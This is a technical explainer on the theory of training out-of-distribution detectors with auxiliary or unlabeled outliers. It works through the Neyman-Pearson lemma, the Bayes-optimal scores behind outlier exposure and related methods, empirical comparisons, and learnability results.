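# Training out-of-distribution detectors on auxiliary or unlabeled outliers: what the theory shows

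## The detection problem and the data a detector can be trained on

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in origin from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It is needed because a classifier has a fixed list of answers and returns one of them for any input. A model trained to recognise certain skin lesions will label an image as one of those lesions even when a clinic sends it a picture of some other skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) opens with this example. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs for which nobody should rely on the classifier's answer, so that a person can look at them.

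A detector can be trained on examples of what it should reject. No training set can include every kind of outlier, and most of the theory concerns the difference between the outliers available in training and those that appear later.

The running example is a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. The related collection CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) notes that one of them is "pickup truck". If people send the classifier photographs of pickups, none of its ten classes is correct.

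The CIFAR-10 photographs are treated as samples from a distribution, P_in. Inputs from P_in are in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are outliers. P_out is the distribution of test outliers, which the detector receives in use. Whether an input is an outlier depends on its source, not its appearance. A badly lit CIFAR-10 truck is still in-distribution, while a clear photograph of a typical pickup is an outlier because CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickups.

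### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each input a score and rejects the input as an outlier if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score for a classifier is its highest class probability. This score works when the classifier gives one class a high probability on familiar inputs (0.98 for "truck") and spreads the probability across several classes on outliers, but neural networks often give one class a high probability on outliers too.

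For example, a detector might score ten photographs. Six come from CIFAR-10 and score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.77 and 0.55. Four show pickups and score 0.93, 0.60, 0.42 and 0.30; the classifier confidently classifies the first of these as a truck. Rejecting a CIFAR-10 photograph is a false alarm, and accepting a pickup is a missed outlier. Moving the score threshold for acceptance reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

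| Threshold | CIFAR-10 photographs rejected | Pickups accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.94 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

Researchers usually report two summaries of this trade-off. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Accepting five of the six CIFAR-10 photographs in the toy list would reach only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55 to accept all six. Two of the four pickups score higher than that, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random outlier, with ties counted as half. The toy list has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The pickup at 0.93 scores below two of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the one at 0.60 below five, and the other two below all six. That makes 19 correctly ordered pairs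 and an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

The literature uses two versions of FPR95. The definition above holds in-distribution acceptance at 95%, as does *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the *outliers* and report the share of in-distribution inputs that raise a false alarm. On the toy list, their threshold falls just above 0.93, which rejects four CIFAR-10 photographs and gives an FPR95 of 67%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that use each version and notes that they cite one another while switching between the two without explanation. AUROC is the same under both versions.

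Any such figure also applies only to one particular set of test outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed this in 2023 with two published detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, and used the same threshold for every outlier set. ODIN missed 4.3% of outliers from Tiny ImageNet (photographs of objects), 11.4% of those from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% of those from SVHN (house numbers). SNGP missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% of the same sets, so it did worse than ODIN on Tiny ImageNet but better on the other two.

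*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, July 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, found more consistency. It ranked fourteen methods by AUROC, once on outliers resembling the training images and once on outliers far from them. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92. This is reassuring for choosing a method but less so for predicting the error rate a user will see, because methods can rank identically on two sets of outliers and still miss far more of one set than of the other.

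### The best detector when both distributions are known

How good could a detector possibly be? If P_in and P_out are both known, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson settled the question in 1933. Write p_in(x) and p_out(x) for the two densities at an input x. The likelihood ratio is p_out(x)/p_in(x), which is large where outliers are common and in-distribution inputs rare. Choose a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule that respects the limit rejects more outliers than this one: reject x when the likelihood ratio is at least λ, with λ set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α. (If no λ hits α exactly, the rule has to toss a suitably weighted coin for inputs right at the threshold.)

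The proof is a budget argument. Let R be the set of inputs that the ratio rule rejects, and S the set that some rival rule rejects, also with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Only the inputs on which they disagree matter. Those in R but not in S have an outlier density of at least λ times the in-distribution density, and those in S but not in R have less than λ times. Since R uses up the whole allowance α, the part of S outside R cannot hold more in-distribution probability than the part of R outside S. Hence

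P_out(S outside R) ≤ λ · P_in(S outside R) ≤ λ · P_in(R outside S) ≤ P_out(R outside S),

and the rival rejects no more outliers than the ratio rule does.

For example, suppose in-distribution inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and outliers come from N(2,1). The likelihood ratio is e^(2x−2), which grows with x, so the best rule rejects everything above some cut-off. For a 5% false-alarm rate the cut-off is 1.645, where the ratio is about 3.6, and the rule detects 64% of outliers. It detects 37% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 76% at 10%. Because the two distributions overlap, no detector can detect more outliers at the same false-alarm rate.

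The same ordering of inputs is best for someone who would rather weigh the two errors by cost than cap one of them; as Paplhám and colleagues note, only the threshold changes. It also yields the highest possible AUROC, since the ratio has the best detection rate at every false-alarm rate and AUROC is the average of the detection rate over all of them. There is a Bayesian reading as well, which Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, spell out. If a share π of incoming inputs are outliers, the probability that x is one is

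1 / (1 + (1 − π)/(π · ratio)).

A ratio of 3.6 means a 29% chance that x is an outlier if one input in ten is an outlier, and a 78% chance if one in two is. The outlier fraction π changes these probabilities but not which of two inputs is more likely to be an outlier.

### Three supplies of training data

The lemma assumes that P_out is known. In practice, the person building a detector has plenty of samples from P_in but does not know which outliers the detector will encounter. The available data determine what can replace P_out in the ratio.

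The builder may have only in-distribution data, in which case the natural approach is to estimate p_in and reject inputs where it is low. Zhang and Wischik point out that this amounts to a likelihood-ratio test with a constant in place of p_out, which assumes that outliers are spread evenly over all inputs. In the Gaussian example, the low-density rule rejects inputs beyond 1.96 on either side and detects 52% of the N(2,1) outliers, against 64% for the true ratio. But it detects practically none if the outliers come from N(0, 0.1²), a narrow spike at the centre of the in-distribution data (a variant of an example in their paper). The true ratio is highest at zero, and a rule that rejects inputs within 0.063 of zero detects 47% of these outliers with the same 5% false-alarm rate. Something similar happens with real images, where density models fitted to CIFAR-10 give higher density to photographs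 of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test photographs. Several impossibility theorems address how far in-distribution data can go by itself.

With training outliers, the builder also has a sample from some distribution P_aux and uses it in place of P_out. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues took 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of pictures scraped from the web, and removed everything that also appears in the CIFAR collections, so that no pickup used in testing had appeared in training. Their method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on these pictures. Much of this literature calls such training outliers "auxiliary". A large, varied set of them is not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives two examples: translation from a language with few speakers, and monitoring factory machines by sound, where recordings of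 healthy machines are easy to gather but defects are rare. Even a large set is incomplete. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) includes this in its definitions, where training outliers occupy only part of the space that outliers can occupy and P_aux differs from P_out.

The third possibility is to let the deployed classifier collect the data. Whatever people send it is free, and some of it will be outliers, but nobody has marked which. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, call this wild data and describe it as a mixture:

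P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out,

where π, the outlier fraction, is above zero. If π is 0.1, then 10,000 submitted photographs contain about 1,000 outliers somewhere among them. The builder also keeps the clean CIFAR-10 set, and the comparison between the clean set and the mixture is what carries the information. Statisticians knew the arrangement earlier as semi-supervised anomaly detection or novelty detection, the names that *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) uses for a pure sample plus a contaminated one.

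Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that wild data often matches the test outliers much better than anything collected offline, which seems right as long as the stream stays the same. They distinguish this case from one where the outliers in the mixture differ from those that come later. In the second case, the outliers in the mixture, like any other training outliers, may not resemble the test outliers.

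### Learning from a finite sample

A detector learns from a finite sample, and theorems about it need to account for the richness of the hypothesis class, the set of detectors that the learning procedure may choose from. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, detectors on the number line that reject everything above some cut-off have d = 1. They can accept or reject any single point, but given two points, they cannot reject the smaller and accept the larger. If the class also includes detectors that reject everything below a cut-off, all four labelings of two points are possible, but no detector can reject only the middle of three points, so d = 2.

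Excess error is the share of outliers that the learned detector misses, minus the smallest share that any detector in the class could miss within the same false-alarm limit. In the example with N(2,1) outliers, the best cut-off misses 36% of them. A procedure that chose a cut-off of 1.8 would miss 42%, an excess error of 6 percentage points.

In *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Kalan and Kpotufe (2024) derive how fast excess error falls with the number n of sample outliers when P_in is known and α is below one half. The rate depends on whether the class contains two detectors that each reject something the other accepts, while both accept some third input. Every class with d of 3 or more contains such a pair. For classes that do, the worst-case excess error shrinks like √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many outliers. For other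 classes, it shrinks faster or is zero. For example, if the only choice is a cut-off above which to reject, the builder needs no outliers, because the best choice is the lowest cut-off that the false-alarm limit allows.

Sample outliers help choose between rejection rules that in-distribution data cannot rank. If the in-distribution is N(0,1), rejecting above 1.645 and rejecting below −1.645 have the same false-alarm rate, but outliers from N(2,1) show that rejecting on the right detects more of them. The n in √(d/n), however, counts only outliers from the distribution the detector will be tested on. If training outliers come from N(2,1) and test outliers from N(−2,1), the procedure learns to reject on the right and detects about 0.01% of the test outliers. Adding more training outliers from N(2,1) makes it more likely to choose the wrong side.

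Coverage is the extent to which the training outliers put probability where the test outliers fall. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) describes the extreme case, a region that test outliers reach and training outliers never do. If in-distribution data also stays out of the region, a detector that accepts everything in it and one that rejects everything in it make the same errors on the training data, however much of it there is. In use, the first detector misses every outlier from the region and the second misses none.

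A detector can still work when its training outliers cover the test outliers poorly. In the same paper, Kalan and Kpotufe observe that very different outlier distributions can share the same best detector. For example, training on outliers from N(4,1) would give the best rule against N(2,1), because both ratios rise with x. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2018, when a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also detected emojis and letters of the alphabet. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real pictures work well as training outliers because they resemble the test outliers or overlap with them, but in 2022 they called this an open question. A theorem has to address the more precise question of what can be guaranteed about the share of test outliers a detector will miss when P_aux differs from P_out.

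## What outlier exposure trains a classifier to estimate

Any guarantee about which outliers a detector will miss must start from the score its training produces. A short calculation gives this score for outlier exposure (OE), and it can differ from the likelihood ratio even when the training outliers match the test outliers exactly.

Write f_k(x) for the probability that the classifier gives class k at input x, and K for the number of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the classifier to minimise

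E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_aux[−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x)].

E_in averages over labeled in-distribution data, with y the correct class. It averages the cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. E_aux averages over training outliers, and its loss is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution over the classes. Suppose one of the CIFAR-10 classifier's training outliers is an image of a teapot. If the classifier gives "truck" 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01, the penalty is 4.15. If it gives every class 0.1, the penalty is 2.30, the lowest possible.

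The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and they chose these values on separate validation outliers so that classification accuracy barely changed. For images, they mostly took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more epochs (passes through the data) with the outlier term added. They also suggested replacing the uniform target with the class frequencies when some classes are much more common than others. In use, the score is the highest class probability.

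### The classifier that minimises the objective

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out the Bayes-optimal classifier for this objective, the one that minimises it given unlimited data and a model able to represent any function. Such a model can choose its output at each input independently, so the objective splits into one small problem per input. At x, in-distribution data contribute in proportion to p_in(x) and training outliers in proportion to λ·p_aux(x):

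p_in(x) · Σ_k p(k|x,in)(−log f_k(x)) + λ·p_aux(x) · Σ_k (1/K)(−log f_k(x)).

Here p(k|x,in) is the true probability of class k given that x is in-distribution. Now define

p(in|x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ·p_aux(x)).

This is the probability that x is in-distribution if someone mixes in-distribution inputs and training outliers in the ratio 1 to λ. Dividing the per-input problem by p_in(x) + λ·p_aux(x) does not change which f is best, and leaves

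−Σ_k t_k log f_k(x), with t_k = p(in|x)·p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

The t_k sum to 1, so this is again a cross-entropy, with t as the target. It equals the entropy of t, which f cannot affect, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of f from t, which is never negative and is zero only when f = t. The Bayes-optimal output is therefore

f_k(x) = p(in|x)·p(k|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

This is Theorem 2 of Bitterwolf and colleagues, who prove it with Lagrange multipliers.

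For example, if in-distribution inputs and training outliers are equally dense at a blurry picture and λ is 1, then p(in|x) is 0.5. If nine in ten CIFAR-10 inputs like it are trucks and the rest automobiles, the optimal classifier gives "truck" 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.50, "automobile" 0.10 and each of the other eight classes 0.05. Lowering λ to 0.5 raises p(in|x) to 0.67 and the probability of "truck" to 0.63. In general, OE multiplies each class probability's difference from 1/K by p(in|x), so the order of the classes never changes, unless p(in|x) is zero and they all tie.

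### Which scores are interchangeable

Other methods train on the same two samples but produce different scores. To compare these scores, Bitterwolf and colleagues call two of them equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions. They prove that this holds exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other.

If one score is a strictly increasing function of another, the two order every pair of inputs the same way, so they have the same AUROC, which depends only on order. Conversely, suppose all in-distribution inputs are at a single point a and all outliers are at a single point b. The AUROC is then 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether a scores above, level with or below b. Two scores with equal AUROCs for every choice of a and b must therefore order every pair of inputs the same way. Scores that order inputs the same way also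 have the same FPR95.

The simplest method is a binary discriminator, a network with one output, trained to tell in-distribution inputs from training outliers. The per-input argument gives its optimum at once: the output is p(in|x), which Bitterwolf and colleagues label s1. Dividing through by p_in(x) shows how it relates to the likelihood ratio:

s1 = 1 / (1 + λ · p_aux(x)/p_in(x)).

This falls strictly as the ratio p_aux(x)/p_in(x) rises, for any λ, so thresholding s1 is the Neyman-Pearson rule with P_aux in place of P_out. When the training outliers are uniform noise, s1 ranks inputs exactly as p_in does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, used the same identity in the other direction, recovering the density ratio from an ordinary binary classifier instead of fitting a generative model to each distribution.

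Another method adds a background class, an extra output K+1 that collects all the training outliers. At the optimum this class gets 1 − p(in|x), and each ordinary class gets p(in|x)·p(k|x,in). One minus the background probability is s1 again. Many users instead take the highest probability among the ordinary classes. Write c(x) for the highest of the true class probabilities p(k|x,in). The score is then

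s2 = p(in|x) · c(x).

For OE, the highest class probability is

s3 = p(in|x) · (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K.

A background-class network can reproduce it: spread the background probability evenly over the K ordinary classes and take the highest total.

Energy training looks quite different but leads back to s1. The energy of an input is −log Σ_k exp(z_k), where the z_k are the logits, the raw outputs that the softmax function turns into class probabilities. Training penalises in-distribution inputs for energy above a margin m_in and outliers for energy below a higher margin m_out, in both cases by the square of the shortfall. Adding a constant to all the logits changes the energy and leaves the class probabilities alone, so at the optimum the energy is free to take its own best value. That value minimises

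p(in|x)·(E − m_in)² + (1 − p(in|x))·(m_out − E)²,

which gives the weighted average E = p(in|x)·m_in + (1 − p(in|x))·m_out. With margins of −20 and −10, an input with p(in|x) = 0.9 gets energy −19, and one with p(in|x) = 0.6 gets −16. Negative energy rises strictly with p(in|x), so it is equivalent to s1 (Theorem 3).

The three scores can rank the same inputs differently. For example, in a problem with two classes, input A could have p(in|x) = 0.9 and a top class probability c(x) of 0.6, while input B has p(in|x) = 0.6 and c(x) = 0.8.

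| Score | Methods that yield it | Input A | Input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Binary discriminator, background-class probability, energy | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| s2 | Background class, top ordinary class | 0.54 | 0.48 | A |
| s3 | Outlier exposure | 0.59 | 0.68 | B |

If the test outliers follow P_aux and make up the same share of inputs as in training, B has a 40% chance of being an outlier and A only 10%, yet OE rejects A first. Subtracting 1/K makes s3 depend more on the classifier's certainty than s2 does. The effect shrinks as the number of classes grows, because s3 exceeds s2 by (1 − p(in|x))/K. With ten classes and the same numbers, s3 is 0.55 for A and 0.52 for B, so OE rejects B first.

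Changing λ can also change the rankings by s2 and s3, but not the ranking by s1. The table assumes λ = 1. If the densities at A and B stay fixed, s2 ranks A higher only when λ exceeds about 0.64, and s3 only when λ exceeds 6. At λ = 0.5, the value that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, a detector using either s2 or s3 would reject A first.

### Where the optimal scores fail

If test outliers follow P_aux, no score beats s1. Even then, OE can fail completely, as a thought experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows. A classifier must identify which country issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Half the photographs show the national side, which differs by country, and half show the common side, which is the same everywhere. The training outliers are poker chips.

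On a common side, the best classifier gives each country probability 1/K, so c(x) = 1/K and s3 is 1/K whatever the value of p(in|x). On a poker chip, p(in|x) is 0 and s3 is also 1/K. Even if every test outlier is a poker chip, OE gives half the coins the same score as the chips. Its AUROC is 0.75, and any threshold that accepts 95% of the coins accepts every chip. Both s1 and s2 separate coins from chips perfectly, s2 because common sides score 1/K and chips score 0. Full coverage is therefore not sufficient for OE, which also needs in-distribution inputs to have recognisable classes.

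If test outliers differ from P_aux, s1 is no longer guaranteed to be the best score, because it still ranks inputs by p_in/p_aux. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that s2 and s3 depend less on the choice of training outliers, since the factor c(x) depends only on the in-distribution classes. They recommend s2 as the safest choice in an unknown situation, and leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally worse than s3.

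The argument has a gap, however, because c(x) is defined only where in-distribution data have some density. A photograph of a pickup may well lie where p_in is zero. If training outliers have density there, p(in|x) is zero and all three scores are at their minimum, as they should be. If they don't, p(in|x) is zero divided by zero, and the objective contains no term for that input, so every output gives the same loss. The network's output then depends on its inductive bias, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training procedure. Classifiers often do give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs, which would make c(x) useful, but this is an empirical regularity that the theorem doesn't establish.

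In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training outliers with some density at every possible input. Zhang and colleagues add a little Gaussian noise to the images from both distributions, which makes the ratio well defined everywhere. If only the outliers had noise, a classifier could separate the two samples by their noise level. But a finite sample of slightly noisy photographs still contains nothing far from a photograph. A well-defined ratio also doesn't guarantee that unusual inputs get a low p(in|x). In the Gaussian example with P_in = N(0,1), P_aux = N(2,1) and λ = 1, p(in|x) at x = −5 is 0.999994, although an in-distribution input that far out is extremely rare.

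With a limited sample, a network may not learn the Bayes-optimal solution, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to it can be infinitely slow. They also found that the network can rely on an irrelevant difference between the in-distribution and outlier samples. When the training outliers had been resized by a different method from the CIFAR images, the discriminator reached 100% training accuracy from the resizing traces and learned nothing that carried over to new outliers. Using these traces does minimise the objective, since p(in|x) is 0 or 1 for such data.

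### How the methods compare in practice

In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same architecture (a Wide Residual Network), schedule and image augmentations, so that a difference in results would reflect the objective or the score. The exception was the energy method, which fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for ten epochs. The researchers took the training outliers from OpenImages, about nine million photographs shrunk to CIFAR size, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn that collection over offensive pictures.

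The table gives FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted) for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The seven sets of test outliers are CIFAR-100, SVHN house numbers, classrooms, faces, 80 Million Tiny Images and two kinds of synthetic noise. Most rows are averages of five runs, but the plain classifier and the energy method had one run each.

| Method | Score | All seven sets | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
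| Plain classifier, no outliers | top class probability | 53.0% | 60.4% | 47.9% |
| Outlier exposure | s3 | 15.5% | 54.4% | 11.4% |
| Background class | s1 | 19.2% | 73.0% | 3.9% |
| Background class | s2 | 16.0% | 55.4% | 8.5% |
| Discriminator sharing a network with the classifier | s1 | 20.5% | 77.2% | 5.3% |
| The same network, both outputs combined | s2 | 16.3% | 57.1% | 8.8% |
| Energy | equivalent to s1 | 18.6% | 65.6% | 10.4% |

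Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform similarly, and the averages support this. Over five combinations of in-distribution data and training outliers, OE, the background class and the shared discriminator all averaged between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for a plain classifier. Scores s2 and s3 from the same background-class network differed by less than 0.1 points on average, as expected from their formulas when there are ten or more classes.

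On CIFAR-10, though, the gap between s1 and the other two scores is three or four points, while repeated runs varied by well under one. Which score does better also depends on the outliers. Of the CIFAR-100 test photographs, which resemble the CIFAR-10 ones, s1 accepted about three quarters, whereas the scores that include the classifier's certainty accepted a little over half. On house numbers s1 did better. When CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution data, the background class averaged 31.1% with s1 and 35.5% with s2, so the overall order reversed.

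Better training outliers removed most of the disadvantage of s1. When trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR was drawn, the shared discriminator accepted 24.7% of CIFAR-100 photographs and OE accepted 26.1%. These runs also used lighter augmentation, so the outliers were not the only change. The formulas lead us to expect this improvement, because s1 relies entirely on the training outliers and gains the most when they cover the test outliers.

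Worse training outliers had the opposite effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with house numbers as the only training outliers. The shared discriminator rejected every house number in the test set but accepted 77% of CIFAR-100 photographs, 96% of classrooms and 100% of uniform noise. Its AUROC on noise was 0.39, worse than guessing. The discriminator trained on OpenImages had rejected all the noise, although neither set of training outliers contains any. Noise lies in the undefined region, where training does not determine the output, so the two networks could give opposite results. Combining the discriminator with the classifier (s2) raised the average AUROC from 0.58 to 0.90, which supports the advice to use s2. But s2 did not always improve FPR95, which for the background class averaged 63% with s2 and 54% with s1.

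The experiments also measure how far real training is from the Bayes-optimal account. In theory, a discriminator trained separately has the same optimum as one that shares a network with the classifier. On CIFAR-10, however, the separate one averaged 23.5% and the shared one 19.6% (one run each). Sharing helps because the features that distinguish trucks from cats also help distinguish trucks from other things. The effect of λ depends on the dataset. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, OE stayed within 14% to 16% on CIFAR-10 but improved from 52% to 33% on CIFAR-100.

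Unlike a discriminator, the OE objective needs class labels for its in-distribution data. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, OE could use only that tenth and averaged 86%, while the shared discriminator learned from all the images and averaged 28%.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the 2022 finding, using a standard benchmark (OpenOOD v1.5) and a different network (ResNet-18). It compared OE with OCL, a method that gives outliers a class of their own, and neither was consistently ahead. On CIFAR-10, OE did better on both near outliers, which resemble the training classes (19.8% against 22.6%), and far ones (13.1% against 14.4%). On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes of larger photographs, OCL did better by about a point on both groups.

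### Whether uniform labels discard something useful

In the same 2026 paper, Wan and colleagues mainly criticise the uniform target. In their example, a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks is trained with school buses as outliers, and the uniform label ignores that a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. They measure separation by a margin, the average score of in-distribution inputs minus that of outliers, and argue that uniform labels flatten the predictions on outliers so far that the margin shrinks. They call this over-softening. Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform label with a softened copy of the classifier's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T above 1 and applies softmax again. Training adjusts T along with the network.

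If two classes have logits that differ by 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A gradient step of size η towards the uniform label reduces the difference by 0.76η. With temperature T = 2, the label is 0.73 and 0.27, and a step of the same size reduces the difference by only 0.30η. Wan and colleagues prove more generally that a step with any finite T shrinks the gap between the two highest logits by less than a step towards the uniform label does.

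Their proof does not settle whether less shrinking means better detection. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the margin, so a smaller value of the bound would not show that the margin itself is smaller. The bound also includes a remainder with no limit on its size. One step of the proof needs a lower estimate but substitutes a larger quantity, and the remainder accounts for the difference.

Even without the remainder, the bound is highest when the classifier gives all outliers uniform probabilities. The bound subtracts two terms. The first is 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−μ)), where μ is the average gap between the top two logits on outliers, and it is smallest when μ is zero. The second is proportional to the variance of the gap and vanishes when every gap is zero. This result is expected because the top class probability cannot go below 1/K, and a uniform prediction reaches that minimum. Uniform labels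 can reduce the margin only by lowering the scores of in-distribution inputs, through the weights that both kinds of input share. The single-step analysis omits this effect because it assumes that each input's logits can change independently.

The Bayes-optimal account also gives no reason to prefer softened labels. Where only outliers occur, training with a fixed T above 1 converges only when the prediction equals its own softened copy, which is true only of the uniform distribution. Softened labels therefore lead to the same prediction as uniform ones, but more slowly. Where in-distribution inputs also occur, setting the gradient to zero gives the OE formula with 1/K replaced by the softened prediction. For the two inputs in the earlier example, T = 2 raises B's score from 0.68 to 0.73 and A's only from 0.590 to 0.595. B is more likely to be an outlier, so the ranking gets worse if the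 test outliers follow P_aux.

Any advantage must then come from finite training, and there Wan and colleagues do report one. When T and the network trained together, AOE had a lower FPR95 than OE in all six comparisons:

| In-distribution data | Near outliers, OE | Near outliers, AOE | Far outliers, OE | Far outliers, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
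| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvements are about two points. The large one, on far outliers for CIFAR-100, comes mainly from images of house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 52% to 25% with a standard deviation of about 10 points between runs. Randomly generated soft labels, which carry no information about which class an outlier resembles, lowered the same CIFAR-100 average to 50.2%, just over half the improvement. With a Wide Residual Network in place of ResNet-18, OE reached 36.3% with its labels unchanged and AOE reached 35.0%. These results suggest that much of the benefit depends on how a particular network trains, though preserving the resemblance between outliers and classes may explain some of it. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the training outliers are far from all the classes, since the softened labels are then nearly uniform.

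Coverage made a far larger difference in the same experiments. The near-outlier figure for CIFAR-100 averages two test sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. OE accepted 0.2% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers and 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, while AOE accepted 0.3% and 59.9%. Both methods trained on outliers from Tiny ImageNet-597, which has a source closely related to Tiny ImageNet's but shares no categories with either test set.

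## Whether detection can be learned, with and without sample outliers

In Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, detectors trained with outlier exposure accepted almost no outliers from one test set but most of those from another. A better training method might have closed this gap, or the training data might have lacked information that any method would need. Learnability theory addresses the second possibility by working out what the best possible method could achieve with a given kind of data.

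### What a learner must achieve

Suppose a share π of test inputs are outliers. A detector h then makes errors on a share

R(h) = (1 − π) · P_in(h rejects) + π · P_out(h accepts)

of all inputs. A learner is a procedure that takes a training sample and returns a detector from some hypothesis class. Its excess error, in this setting, is R for the returned detector minus the smallest R that any detector in the class achieves on the same pair (P_in, P_out). Detection is learnable for a set of allowed pairs if some learner, given enough samples, comes within any chosen ε of the best detector for every pair in the set.

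Most of the difficulty comes from requiring learning to succeed for every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions. Ordinary supervised learning needs no restriction on the distributions if the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, because the training and test data come from the same distribution. A detector trained only on in-distribution data must handle outliers that never appeared in its sample, so whether detection can be learned depends on which pairs are allowed.

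*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The error it analyzes also counts in-distribution inputs that the detector puts in the wrong class, which cannot happen when there is only one class. The paper requires one learner to succeed for every π from 0 up to 1, because in-distribution data don't show how often outliers will arrive.

### Why overlap prevents learning

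The requirement about π leads to a necessary condition. For a given P_in and P_out, the learner's average false-alarm rate F and average miss rate M after n samples do not depend on π, since the sample comes from P_in alone. The average error (1 − π)F + πM is therefore a straight line in π. If the learner succeeds at every π, these lines converge to the smallest achievable error, R*(π), as n grows. So R* must itself be a straight line:

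R*(π) = (1 − π) · R*(0) + π · R*(1).

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They show that it holds exactly when, for any ε > 0, the class contains a detector whose false-alarm rate and miss rate are each within ε of the lowest in the class.

The Gaussian example with P_in = N(0,1) and P_out = N(2,1) violates the condition. R*(0) is zero because accepting everything raises no false alarms, and R*(1) is zero because rejecting everything misses no outliers. The condition would then require R*(½) to be zero too, but the best detector at π = ½ rejects inputs above 1 and is wrong on 16% of all inputs.

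The same thing happens whenever the two distributions overlap and the class can bring each kind of error to zero separately. The overlap means that both densities are at least some c > 0 on a region of positive volume v. Accepting an input in that region misses outliers and rejecting it raises false alarms, so every detector has an error of at least min(π, 1 − π)·c·v. This is above zero, while the linear condition requires the smallest error to be zero. No useful class is therefore learnable when all pairs are allowed, because P_in and P_out can both put all their probability on an input that one detector accepts and another rejects.

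This theorem is more about the unknown π than the missing outliers. In the Gaussian example, even a learner that knew both distributions would fail without knowing π, because the best cut-off is 1 when half of the inputs are outliers and 2.10 when a tenth are. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that overlap alone does not rule out learning when π is fixed and known in advance. Limiting the false-alarm rate to α also avoids the problem, because the Neyman-Pearson rule for a given α does not depend on π.

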